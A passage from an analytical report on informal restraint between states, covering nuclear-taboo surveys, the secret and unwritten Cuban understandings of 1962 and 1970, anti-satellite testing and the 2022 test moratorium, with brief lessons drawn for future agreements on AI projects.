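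In the largest recent test, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) presented the Iran scenario to 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024. They varied how many soldiers would die if the ground war continued, and told most respondents that a nuclear strike would prevent any further American deaths.

| Survey | Strike | Expected American deaths without it | Preferred the strike |
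|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 20,000 | 67% |
| 2015 | Nuclear, 100,000 killed | 20,000 | 55.6% |
| 2015 | Nuclear, 2 million killed | 20,000 | 47.7% |
| 2024 | Nuclear, 100,000 killed | Not mentioned | 13.8% |
| 2024 | Nuclear, 100,000 killed | 40,000 | 50% |
| 2024 | Nuclear, 2 million killed | Not mentioned | 14.8% |
| 2024 | Nuclear, 2 million killed | 40,000 | 35.9% |

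Even when only 100 American soldiers were at risk, more than 20% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike. Support was much higher among people with punitive views on matters such as the death penalty. Slovic and colleagues argue that there is evidence against a taboo because support rose with the number of American lives at risk. This rise shows that many people weigh nuclear use like other military options. But half the respondents rejected the smaller strike even with 40,000 American lives at stake, and their choice alone does not show whether they objected on principle or because the strike would kill 100,000 people to save 40,000.

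Support in 2024 was lower than in 2015, even at twice the American losses. This may not mean that opinion has changed, because the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, with Republicans and Democrats in nearly equal numbers.

### What public opinion shows about leaders

Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to restrain a president who is considering nuclear weapons in a major war. The surveys support that conclusion for a war like the one they describe, where the enemy struck first and a nuclear attack would save thousands of soldiers. Nixon's position in 1969 was very different because much of the public wanted to leave Vietnam.

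The surveys are much weaker evidence of what a president would want to do. Respondents decide in a few minutes, without advisers or responsibility for what follows. Slovic and colleagues reasonably worry that leaders are prone to the same biases, but they tested members of the public. Tannenwald's evidence also suggests that the norm worked partly through groups that surveys of the American public leave out, such as allied governments and senior officials.

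Foreign publics may restrain nuclear use less than American leaders have assumed. In survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, respondents supported a nuclear strike by an allied or partner country at least as much as one by their own. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by a foreign country. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, however, so respondents did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

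### What the nuclear powers have put in writing

The nuclear powers have accepted only partial limits on nuclear use, although eighty years of non-use should have produced a treaty against it if restraint tends to lead to formal limits. They have promised, for example, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China has had a policy of no first use since it acquired the bomb. The World Court advised in 1996 that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether that held when a state's survival was at stake.

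In 2017, 122 states without nuclear weapons voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, which entered into force in 2021, bans using or possessing nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined. The treaty therefore codifies the taboo but does not bind the states whose restraint matters most.

In 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the statement in January 2022. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from intervening.

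Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms control talks, and China has consistently rejected three-way negotiations on reducing arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

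The sentence covers less than the taboo. A single strike on a country without nuclear weapons, like the one in the Iran surveys, might not count as a "nuclear war", and the sentence does not forbid threats. Governments can endorse it whether they avoid nuclear war out of fear or conviction, which probably helps explain why it has lasted. Endorsing it also commits them to little that deterrence did not already require.

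### Whether a taboo needs a Hiroshima

The nuclear taboo developed gradually after Hiroshima. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told pollsters they approved of the atomic bombings, and most generals and politicians were little troubled by them. The revulsion that worried the State Department in 1950 grew after that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* lists grassroots antinuclear movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations among the taboo's causes, and says the strategic stalemate between the superpowers contributed later. Tannenwald adds that the norm grew despite steady resistance from the US government. States without the bomb had the most to gain from the norm, since they could not deter a nuclear attack themselves.

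A shock was therefore not enough. It is harder to tell whether one is necessary, because every later decision about nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima, and the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War also followed its heavy use in the First. Governments have sometimes acted without a shock, as in 1995, when they agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind before armies had used them widely. But that was a written ban, and governments gave up far less because the weapons had only modest military value.

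Hiroshima proved that one bomb could destroy a city, so later campaigners did not have to persuade anyone of this or explain which weapons they meant. Opponents of a bid for superintelligence have no such demonstration, and if the first bid gave one state a decisive advantage, the demonstration would come too late to prevent it. By contrast, an act of AI sabotage, such as an attack on a data center, could alarm governments and still leave them time to agree on a rule.

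## Unwritten understandings over Cuba, 1962 and 1970

An unwritten understanding is made between particular people, so each side knows whom to confront if the other breaks its word. But the two sides have no agreed text to consult, no legislature has approved the terms, and a new leader can deny having promised anything. Governments still make such arrangements. Recent examples include the reported 2026 handshake on keeping to New START's limits and the reported agreement on military AI between Presidents Trump and Xi, who left it out of their written statements.

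The best-documented cases concern Cuba. In 1962, Washington and Moscow reached one understanding in letters and another in secret, and in 1970 they clarified the first. Historians can now use confidential records from both sides to compare what each thought it had agreed to.

### The pledge not to invade Cuba

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. He and Khrushchev then negotiated by letter. Nixon's staff later compiled the main passages of their letters, as the State Department's document collection *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan* shows.

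On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if Kennedy declared that the United States would not invade the island or support anyone else who did. The next day, in a public broadcast, he offered to remove the missiles but also asked the United States to remove its own from Turkey. Kennedy replied to the first letter and left Turkey out. He proposed that the Soviet Union remove its weapons under United Nations supervision and promise not to bring them back. Once the UN arrangements were in place, the United States would lift the blockade and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba". On 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he was dismantling the missiles and said he trusted Kennedy's statement that there would be no invasion, treating the conditional offer as if it were already a firm commitment.

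Fidel Castro then refused to allow inspections, so the Soviet Union could not meet Kennedy's condition. In December, Khrushchev asked Kennedy to confirm the pledge and register it at the UN in agreed wording. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had already kept its side by removing the missiles, while it would take years to show that the United States was keeping its promise. He also wanted the pledge to outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy answered that he needed adequate assurances that the weapons were gone and would not return. He also wanted Cuba to commit no aggression in the Americas, a condition he had not set in October, so inspection was not the only obstacle. He left the matter to negotiators in New York, whose talks "eventually just fizzled out", as Nixon's staff later put it.

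Both sides kept to the terms anyway. By 1970 the staff had no evidence that the missiles had returned, and the United States had not invaded.

### The secret assurance on Turkey

On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy invited Dobrynin to his office. They talked alone, according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962). Under their secret deal, the United States was to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The two men did not discuss the Jupiters in Italy.

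Khrushchev tried to get this in writing. On 29 October, Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy an unsigned letter to the president that referred to the arrangement, and Kennedy handed it back the next day. Dobrynin recorded their second conversation in his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), and Kennedy recorded it in the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962).

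| | Dobrynin's record | Robert Kennedy's record |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a deal? | The president confirmed an "understanding" on removing the missiles | There could never be "any kind of a deal or arrangement" |
| What would happen to the Jupiters? | They would go within the period already indicated, with no mention of Cuba | The United States expected to settle the matter with its NATO allies in four or five months |
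| Why return the letter? | It might surface one day and ruin Kennedy's career | It was misleading, and the president would have to send an unwelcome reply |
| What did Dobrynin say? | He asked Kennedy to confirm the understanding again, and Kennedy did | He understood that there was no arrangement |

The two accounts agree on roughly when the missiles would go, but not on whether their removal was part of an understanding with Moscow. Dobrynin's is more convincing, because the Jupiters left Turkey the following spring and he had little reason to invent Kennedy's worries about his own career. Kennedy addressed his memo to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who by Dobrynin's account already knew of the understanding. Kennedy probably wrote the denial for anyone else who might read the file.

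Robert Kennedy could offer only his word. He supported it by naming two other officials who knew of the promise and by recalling that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions from Moscow because he thought refusing would weaken the assurance. If the Jupiters had stayed in Turkey, the Soviet Union would have had no American document to prove that it had been cheated.

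### The submarine base at Cienfuegos

On 4 August 1970, the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov, who was in charge of the embassy while Dobrynin was away, called on Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He read Kissinger a note of complaint about Cuban exiles' attacks on the island. According to the note, Moscow still observed the 1962 understanding and expected Washington to do the same. Kissinger asked what he took the understanding to be. Vorontsov said it meant that the United States would not invade Cuba. He added that an oral statement would be enough to confirm it.

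Three days later, Kissinger gave him one. He said the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's government, and that it understood the Soviet side of the bargain to rule out offensive or nuclear weapons "on Cuban soil". He did not mention inspections, so Moscow now had the pledge that Kennedy had withheld in 1962, though only orally. The phrase "on Cuban soil" also left a gap, because a missile submarine and its supply ship can stay in the water.

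On 18 September, analysts of reconnaissance photographs reported a probable submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. The photographs showed a submarine tender (a ship that supplies and repairs submarines) moored beside four new buoys. They also showed barracks, and a soccer field but no baseball field, which suggested that the residents were not Cuban. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Soviets had done all the work in about 30 days, starting on 15 August, roughly a week after Kissinger's reply.

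American officials then had to work out what Moscow had promised. According to the minutes in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department pointed out on 19 September that the two sides had never made an "agreement" in 1962. They had exchanged letters, some of which crossed, and had discussed only land-based missiles and one type of bomber. Kissinger agreed, and thought the Soviets were probably not violating any international understanding. At a meeting four days later, Nixon called the understanding "nebulous" but said the base seriously violated it. William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought storing nuclear weapons there would violate it, then called it "very fuzzy". Kissinger told the same meeting that there was no binding agreement and that the United States had never made any additional pledges. He may have meant only in 1962,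 but the minutes do not show him telling his colleagues what he had promised Vorontsov in August.

Kissinger confronted Dobrynin on the afternoon of 25 September, after the Defense Department released details of the base by mistake, and found him "ashen". Kissinger said Washington knew there was a base, but had pretended in public to be unsure so that Moscow could withdraw without an open clash. He said the United States would treat the affair as a training exercise if the tender left. He also now said that the base violated the understanding, because nobody in 1962 had meant to let sea-based missiles replace land-based ones.

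On 6 October, Dobrynin brought a reply that the Soviet Union had done nothing in Cuba that contradicted the understanding and would continue to observe it. He could not promise that Soviet submarines would never visit Cuban ports, but said they would not do so "in an operational capacity".

Kissinger worried that the two governments would quarrel over what counted as a base. On 9 October he gave Dobrynin a typed paper called an "oral note". It stated the American view that the Soviet Union would not maintain any facility in Cuba for supporting or repairing ships armed with nuclear-capable missiles. It also listed specific actions to avoid, such as storing nuclear weapons there or keeping a tender in port for an extended time. Dobrynin telephoned that night to ask whether the ban on repair facilities covered all ships, and Kissinger said it covered only those with nuclear-capable missiles.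 The 1970 understanding was therefore partly written down, but only one side wrote the text, neither signed it, and part of its meaning was clarified only by phone.

The tender left the next day. The Soviet news agency TASS then denied that Moscow was building a base, and the American government called the statement positive. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from 13 October, Kissinger tells officials not to suggest that the United States had forced the Soviets to back down, and to keep his exchanges with Dobrynin within the group. Johnson considered it a major gain that Moscow now accepted that the 1962 understanding covered missile submarines.

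The old understanding helped both sides. Kissinger could demand compliance with a promise Moscow had just repeated, and Moscow could withdraw while claiming it had complied all along. But Moscow may not have given up much. Kissinger thought the base would bring only a marginal gain, since Soviet submarines could already reach most American targets from the Atlantic. The Joint Chiefs, however, thought it would be as useful as having about a third more missile submarines, because each could spend longer on patrol.

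### What counted as a base

The day before Kissinger delivered the oral note, the Joint Chiefs' liaison officer gave him a list of unacceptable Soviet activities that included visits by ballistic missile submarines. The note did not mention port visits. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, had warned that Moscow's reply was only a partial retreat and that Soviet ships might still use Cienfuegos occasionally.

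In December 1970, Radio Havana announced that a submarine was coming with two other vessels, and TASS described their visits as "business calls, under an agreement", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Havana Report*. By February 1971, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig was compiling a list of port calls for *Soviet Submarine Tenders in Cuban Waters* (1971).

The boldest visit came in 1972. According to the chronology in the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council* (1972), a diesel attack submarine arrived in March and stayed in Cuban waters for about ten weeks. On 27 April a tender entered the Bay of Nipe, on the opposite coast from Cienfuegos, and two days later a ballistic missile submarine joined it. According to the CIA's *USSR-Cuba* (1972), no Soviet submarine of that kind had visited a foreign country before. The submarine was designed to launch three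 missiles with a range of 700 nautical miles. It left after a week, and the tender sailed out of the Caribbean six days later.

Moscow could argue that none of this broke the understanding, since a week in port might be a courtesy call and 15 days might not be an "extended deployment" for a tender. Washington could reply that it had objected in 1970 to just this, a missile submarine meeting a supply ship in Cuba. Neither side had defined "operational" or "extended", so the Soviet navy could test the limit gradually. A ban on any missile submarine in Cuban waters would have been a simpler line of the kind Schelling recommended, and this visit would clearly have crossed it.

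### The Soviet brigade of 1979

A dispute over Soviet ground troops in Cuba forced Jimmy Carter's administration to decide what the understandings of 1962 and 1970 covered. On 30 August 1979, Senator Frank Church announced that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade there. The Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Church said there was no likelihood that the Senate would ratify it while the troops remained, according to Time's *The Storm over Cuba*.

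In a statement published by the State Department (1979), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance put the Soviet unit at 2,000 to 3,000 personnel. It had no ships or aircraft with which to attack anyone, and he said that neither the 1962 nor the 1970 understanding covered it. The Carter administration therefore still recognized promises that earlier presidents had made without a treaty, but did not stretch them to cover the unit. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 had suggested that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade, but Kennedy left this out when he restated the terms.

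According to the notes to Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Vance nevertheless said that the status quo was not acceptable. Carter repeated this two days later. No rule required the change they were demanding. In letters published by the Wilson Center (1979), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called the issue "artificially contrived".

The United States did not even have a reliable baseline for Soviet troop numbers in Cuba. CIA Director Stansfield Turner wrote in his *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter* that an estimated 20,000 Soviet military personnel were in Cuba in 1962. American intelligence believed that those associated with the missiles had left and estimated that 500 to 2,000 others remained, but it had no hard count. Signs of Soviet artillery exercises in 1973 and 1974 did not change its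 view. An inspected agreement on troops would have given both governments an accepted starting figure.

Carter addressed the nation on 1 October. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* judges that none of the measures he announced was particularly substantive, and the controversy slowly faded.

### The case for and against secrecy

Secrecy allowed Kennedy to make a concession he was unwilling to make in public. Khrushchev had openly proposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and accepting would have looked like giving up an ally's defenses under threat. Khrushchev might have withdrawn his missiles even without the private assurance, since he also feared war. The historian Barton Bernstein notes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that the American documents do not establish how Kennedy would have acted if Khrushchev had responded differently.

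Private talks also made it easier for Moscow to leave Cienfuegos in 1970. Four days after the leak, three senators told the State Department that they could not stay silent much longer, so Kissinger had little time before domestic politics made a quiet settlement harder. In 1979 the public argument came first, and the Soviet brigade stayed even though Carter had called it unacceptable. Washington also had a much better case against a missile submarine base than against ground troops, so secrecy explains only part of the difference.

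Because the deal over the Jupiter missiles was secret, the public and many officials learned a false history of the missile crisis. When the United States dismantled the Jupiters, it told its embassies in Turkey and Italy to avoid any comparison with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. It also told them not to help the press photograph the work, but not to block photographs either, in case that aroused suspicion. Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, continued to insist that Robert Kennedy had given only an informal assurance. The first authoritative American admission of a deal came in January 1989, according to the Archive. The leaders' ten letters would not have corrected the story, because they do not mention the deal, as Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) points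 out.

This affected how officials discussed Cienfuegos. In a paper for the White House, reproduced in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, Moorer argued that the United States had drawn a line against Soviet military expansion in 1962 and should hold it again. He opposed giving up any American capabilities to get the base removed. Kennedy, however, had secretly promised to give up the Jupiters. The staff summary of the 1962 terms also left out that promise. Kissinger had consulted Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, but McNamara had helped keep the secret for years, and the minutes do not record what he told Kissinger. The mistake may have done little harm in 1970, since the tender left without an American concession. In a more dangerous crisis, officials who believed that firmness alone had worked in 1962 might have refused a trade that could prevent a war.

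Secrecy also lets each side remember a different promise. In August 1970, Kissinger pledged only that the United States would not use military force against Cuba's government. As a sign of good faith, he added that the Coast Guard was protecting a Soviet ship from Cuban exiles. In their October reply, the Soviets welcomed an American reaffirmation that the United States would prevent attacks by exiles, which goes further than anything in Kissinger's record. Between the two exchanges, Nixon told his advisers he wanted to stop restraining the exiles. Alpha-66, a Miami-based group, had sent raiders into Cuba three or four times since May, and the CIA denied any connection with it. Moscow could have seen another raid as a breach while Washington believed it had kept its word. Kissinger's oral note did not resolve this difference. An unwritten promise not to sabotage AI projects would have the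 same weakness if it left unclear whether governments must also restrain private hackers.

A single, visible act is easier to promise in secret than lasting restraint. The Jupiter missiles had to leave Turkey only once, and Moscow could find out whether they had gone. The pledges about invasion and offensive weapons had no end date, so later officials needed to know the terms and repeatedly had to reinterpret them. Promises not to sabotage AI projects or build superintelligence would also have to last. A government would have to tell the intelligence officers and company executives expected to keep them, and each additional person told would make the secret harder to keep.

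## Restraint in space, from spy satellites to test moratoria

No inspectors checked compliance with the Cuban understandings, so American officials relied largely on photographs from aircraft. From 1960 the United States also photographed the Soviet Union from orbit. Moscow at first objected to these satellites, then tolerated them, and in 1972 signed an agreement not to interfere with them. States have also mostly held back from destroying satellites in weapons tests, but no treaty forbids such tests.

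### How spy satellites became acceptable

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the satellite passed over dozens of countries and none protested. West and Azcárate Ortega (2022), in *Norms for Outer Space*, argue that this established in practice a right to fly freely through space. Aircraft had no such right, and in May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Three months later, an American satellite returned its first film of Soviet territory.

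The Soviet position was inconsistent from the start. At the Paris summit that May, Khrushchev reportedly said he objected to spy planes but not to satellites. But in 1962, Soviet diplomats proposed a UN declaration condemning the use of satellites to gather intelligence. Soviet engineers were already designing a "satellite destroyer", which RussianSpaceWeb describes as a response more to American spy satellites than to American anti-satellite weapons.

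The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a ban on spying from space in autumn 1963. It had begun flying its own photographic satellites the year before, so a ban would now have restricted it too. Neither the UN's declaration of legal principles for space that December nor the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 mentioned spying. According to Project Ploughshares' *Norms, space security, and arms control*, states have long accepted the passive military use of satellites as "peaceful" under that treaty.

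The Soviet Union at first had no proven weapon for attacking satellites, so this tolerance was not quite tacit restraint. Between 1968 and 1971 it successfully tested one on its own targets, but it still left American satellites alone.

The two governments put the practice in writing because they wanted to limit missiles. Each had to be able to count the other's, and Moscow would not admit foreign inspectors. In May 1972 they signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification". West and Doucet (2022) note in *A Security Regime for Outer Space* that this phrase was widely understood to mean military reconnaissance satellites. The vague wording let both governments protect satellites they did not discuss in public. The United States did not officially acknowledge having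 any until 1978.

Of the Cold War cases, this one comes closest to a tacit practice becoming a treaty clause. The clause described what both sides had already been doing for about nine years. But tolerance alone might never have produced a clause, since neither side needed one until it wanted to verify limits on missiles. The clause also did not limit the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union stopped testing its interceptor after December 1971, then resumed in 1976 while both agreements were in force. The new tests violated neither agreement, because the Soviet Union attacked only its own targets.

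The ABM Treaty and New START, which repeated the clause, have both since ended. American and Russian spy satellites therefore again depend largely on habit and mutual interest for their protection, although no state is known to have destroyed another's satellite. Any limit on AI would depend partly on the same tolerance of satellites, which can photograph data centers but not the programs running inside them.

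### The record of destructive tests

Weapons that destroy satellites come in two main types. A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft that hits a satellite as it passes. A co-orbital weapon goes into orbit first and then maneuvers towards its target. The Soviet interceptor, a co-orbital weapon, changed its path several times to get close to its target, then exploded, spraying shrapnel effective to about 50 meters.

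The Soviet figures below come from Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), and the altitude range covers the whole program. Trackable pieces are those larger than about 10 centimeters.

| Date | State | Altitude | Trackable pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 (five trials) | Soviet Union | 230–1,000 km | 545 |
| 1976–82 (ten trials) | Soviet Union | 230–1,000 km | 306 |
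| September 1985 | United States | about 555 km | about 285 |
| January 2007 | China | about 865 km | more than 3,500 |
| February 2008 | United States | about 250 km | about 175 |
| March 2019 | India | about 280 km | about 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | about 480 km | more than 1,800 |

The altitude of a test matters as much as the number of pieces it creates. At 250 kilometers, thin air drags most debris down within weeks or months, while at 865 kilometers much of it stays up for decades. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all tests, with 2,773 of them still in orbit. China's single test produced about nine-tenths of those that remain.

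### Restraint or lack of interest?

The Soviet Union last tested the interceptor against a target in June 1982. In August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, announced a moratorium, promising not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other states also refrained. The United States tested its own weapon in September 1985, when a fighter aircraft fired a missile that destroyed an old American satellite. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union conducted none, and in 1986 President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* recounts. The Air Force's program ended in 1988.

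This was real restraint, at least for a few years. Each country had a weapon and reasons to improve it, and Congress made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union kept to its halt even after the American test gave it an excuse to resume testing. But Congress imposed the American restraint on a president who did not want it.

The 1990s are much weaker evidence of restraint. Russia had little money, the United States no longer had a rival whose satellites it urgently needed to destroy, and China did not yet have a proven weapon. Soviet and Russian work also did not stop completely. The Soviet Union flew the rocket for a new interceptor, Naryad-V, in 1990 and 1991, and Secure World Foundation lists a possible covert test in December 1994, when an object broke up in orbit shortly after launch.

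No state is known to have destroyed a satellite in a weapons test between September 1985 and January 2007, apart from a 1986 missile defense experiment in which the United States deliberately crashed two spacecraft into each other at low altitude. In perhaps five of those 21 years, rivals held back from something they wanted to do. For most of the rest, a lack of money or need explains the pause just as well as restraint does.

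### What each new test did to the norm

China ended the pause on 11 January 2007 by destroying one of its own weather satellites. It had never promised not to, so it broke only an expectation. Beijing said nothing for 12 days, but it could not hide the debris. Arms Control Wonk's *War in space?* includes a post by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, dated six days after the test, that mentions talk in Washington of a satellite breaking up.

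Thirteen months later, the United States shot down USA-193, a failed spy satellite that was about to fall to Earth. Officials said its tank of toxic hydrazine fuel could hurt people on the ground, but critics doubted this explanation. The Navy used an SM-3, a missile defense interceptor. The Space Review distinguishes one-off demonstrations with such equipment from the long series of tests that a state needs to develop a dedicated weapon, and the shot was clearly a demonstration. It still showed that the United States could destroy a satellite in low orbit without an anti-satellite program.

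The United States had announced the intercept in advance, given a safety reason and fired at low altitude. India also chose a low target in 2019 and said that the debris would fall within weeks, although some of it stayed in orbit for more than a year. Neither government defended a right to leave debris in space. The remaining norm was narrower than the practice of the 1980s. A state could destroy a satellite if the debris came down soon. Experts surveyed by Project Ploughshares often named anti-satellite tests as bad behavior that no longer drew strong objections.

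Russia then broke even the narrower rule. In November 2021 it destroyed a dead Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1408, with a ground-launched Nudol missile. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russians, sheltered in their capsules, and the following June the station had to dodge debris from the test. Moscow denied that the fragments were dangerous. Russia probably didn't need the collision to develop the missile. Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists eleven known or suspected Nudol flights, at least eight of them likely successful.

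This time the reaction included a call for moratoria as well as criticism. The Arms Control Association's *Russian ASAT Test Creates Massive Debris* quotes the Secure World Foundation urging all four countries that had destroyed satellites to declare them. The United States, one of the four, did so five months later.

### The moratorium of 2022

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It was the first country to make this promise, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), and no international law required it. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022).

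Canada made the same pledge in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). On 7 December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt Resolution 77/41, which calls on all states to make the commitment. SpaceNews reports that China and Russia voted against it and India abstained.

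Voting for the resolution does not commit a state to anything, and far fewer governments have made the pledge themselves. In 2024 the United States told a UN committee that 38 states, including itself, had done so. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* gives the same total for January 2025, and the Lowy Institute still put it at about three dozen in October 2026. New pledges have therefore almost stopped. About three-quarters of the governments that voted for the resolution have not made the pledge, and the United States is the only one of the four testing states that has.

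China and Russia say they want binding rules, and their draft treaty would ban placing weapons in orbit. The treaty would hamper Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system with interceptors in space, but leave states free to build and test ground-based anti-satellite missiles. The American pledge, by contrast, restricts the kind of missile test that China and Russia have carried out and doesn't affect Golden Dome. Both proposals fit the Lowy Institute's conclusion that each side offers rules only where it gives up little that it values.

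Simon Cleobury, a disarmament specialist writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks that no country objects to the test ban in principle but that some do not want to support an American initiative. That may explain some of the votes, but not India's, since India has long preferred legally binding agreements on space to voluntary ones.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had spy satellites, and both needed them to verify a treaty they wanted. Today no comparable agreement among the United States, China and Russia depends on a test ban, so none of them has to accept a ban to get something else it wants.

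### Whether the pledge gives up too little

The American pledge is narrow. It would not have covered any of the Soviet trials of 1968 to 1982, because those interceptors went into orbit first. States may still develop direct-ascent missiles, fly them without hitting anything and even use them in a war. The pledge does not cover jamming, lasers, cyberattacks or close approaches by maneuvering satellites. It also would not have covered two Russian experiments, in 2017 and 2020, in which satellites ejected objects at about 250 and 700 kilometers an hour. The United States called the second a weapons test.

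The first adopters also gave up little. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the other states that joined never had. Secure World Foundation, which supports the moratorium, says weapons that destroy satellites have limited military use. Everyone would know at once who had fired, the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites, and destroying one satellite does little damage to a network of hundreds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* makes a similar case. A military planner could answer that a weapon is hard to trust if nobody has tested it on a real target.

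Defenders of the pledge reply that its narrowness makes it easier to keep. A ban on "space weapons" soon leads to arguments about what counts as a weapon, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. There is no such ambiguity when a missile smashes a satellite. American trackers counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris on the day of the Russian test, and there was no doubt who was responsible. The pledge draws the kind of simple line Schelling described, without the vague terms that the Soviet navy exploited in Cuba.

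The reply is right about detection, since a breach in this repeated game would almost certainly be noticed. But the temptation to break the pledge is also small, so the pledge has not yet faced a hard case. The United States had already gone 14 years without destroying a satellite when it made the pledge, and its restraint since 2022 is weak evidence of what it would do if such a test mattered more. Even so, the pledge is worth having, because it covers the kind of test that has left most of the lasting debris.

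The bigger risk is that states keep the narrow promise and compete in everything it doesn't cover. In recent wars they have used only non-destructive weapons against satellites, according to Secure World Foundation. That may show restraint about debris, but jamming is also cheaper, reversible and easier to deny. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes large-scale electronic attacks by Russia, Iran and others, and increasingly sophisticated Chinese maneuvers close to other satellites.

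### The position in late 2026

Russia's 2021 test was still the most recent of its kind in September 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Meink*. The United States has not withdrawn its pledge, but it no longer promotes it much. In a statement to the UN, the United States (2025) asked for non-binding measures in space without mentioning the one it had already adopted. An American delegate's list of seven proposals for responsible behavior in July 2026 did not include the pledge. Congress has not made the pledge law. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed in January 2023, and the Lowy Institute found no later bill that would bind a president.

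The wider talks have gone badly. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing over procedure (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*). That autumn the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on the subject. When the working group met again in July 2026, the United States called the Outer Space Treaty "essential and sufficient" and rejected bans on particular technologies as unworkable.

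On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States now has "on-orbit space control weapons". No American official had acknowledged this before. Meink gave no details, but Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested he might mean jammers, which leave no debris. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), a general's remarks the next day implied that the weapons could also disable foreign satellites that support attacks on American forces. The 2022 pledge does not forbid such weapons, and neither does the Outer Space Treaty, which bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. A few years earlier, Project Ploughshares had said that an unwritten norm against putting any weapons in orbit still seemed to be holding.

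China responded by warning of an arms race, while Russia said there was still time to prevent one (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026). In December, however, Russia told the UN that it would stop reporting its military satellites, which breaks a 50-year-old agreement, according to Gohd's *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (2026). Other countries can still track the satellites and would detect a destructive test as easily as before, but they will have less information for judging whether a Russian satellite approaching one of theirs is an inspector or a weapon.

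## Keeping to treaties that are not in force

Each government that joined the anti-satellite moratorium wrote its own promise. States that keep to a treaty that is not in force can instead use the limits and definitions that negotiators have already agreed on.

### What a signature commits a state to

A government usually signs a treaty first and ratifies it later, often after a vote in its legislature. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, covers the time in between. It obliges a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". For a state that has signed but not ratified, the duty ends when the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified must wait for the treaty to enter into force, provided that this is not "unduly delayed". (The United States never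 ratified the Vienna Convention either, but accepts much of it as customary law.)

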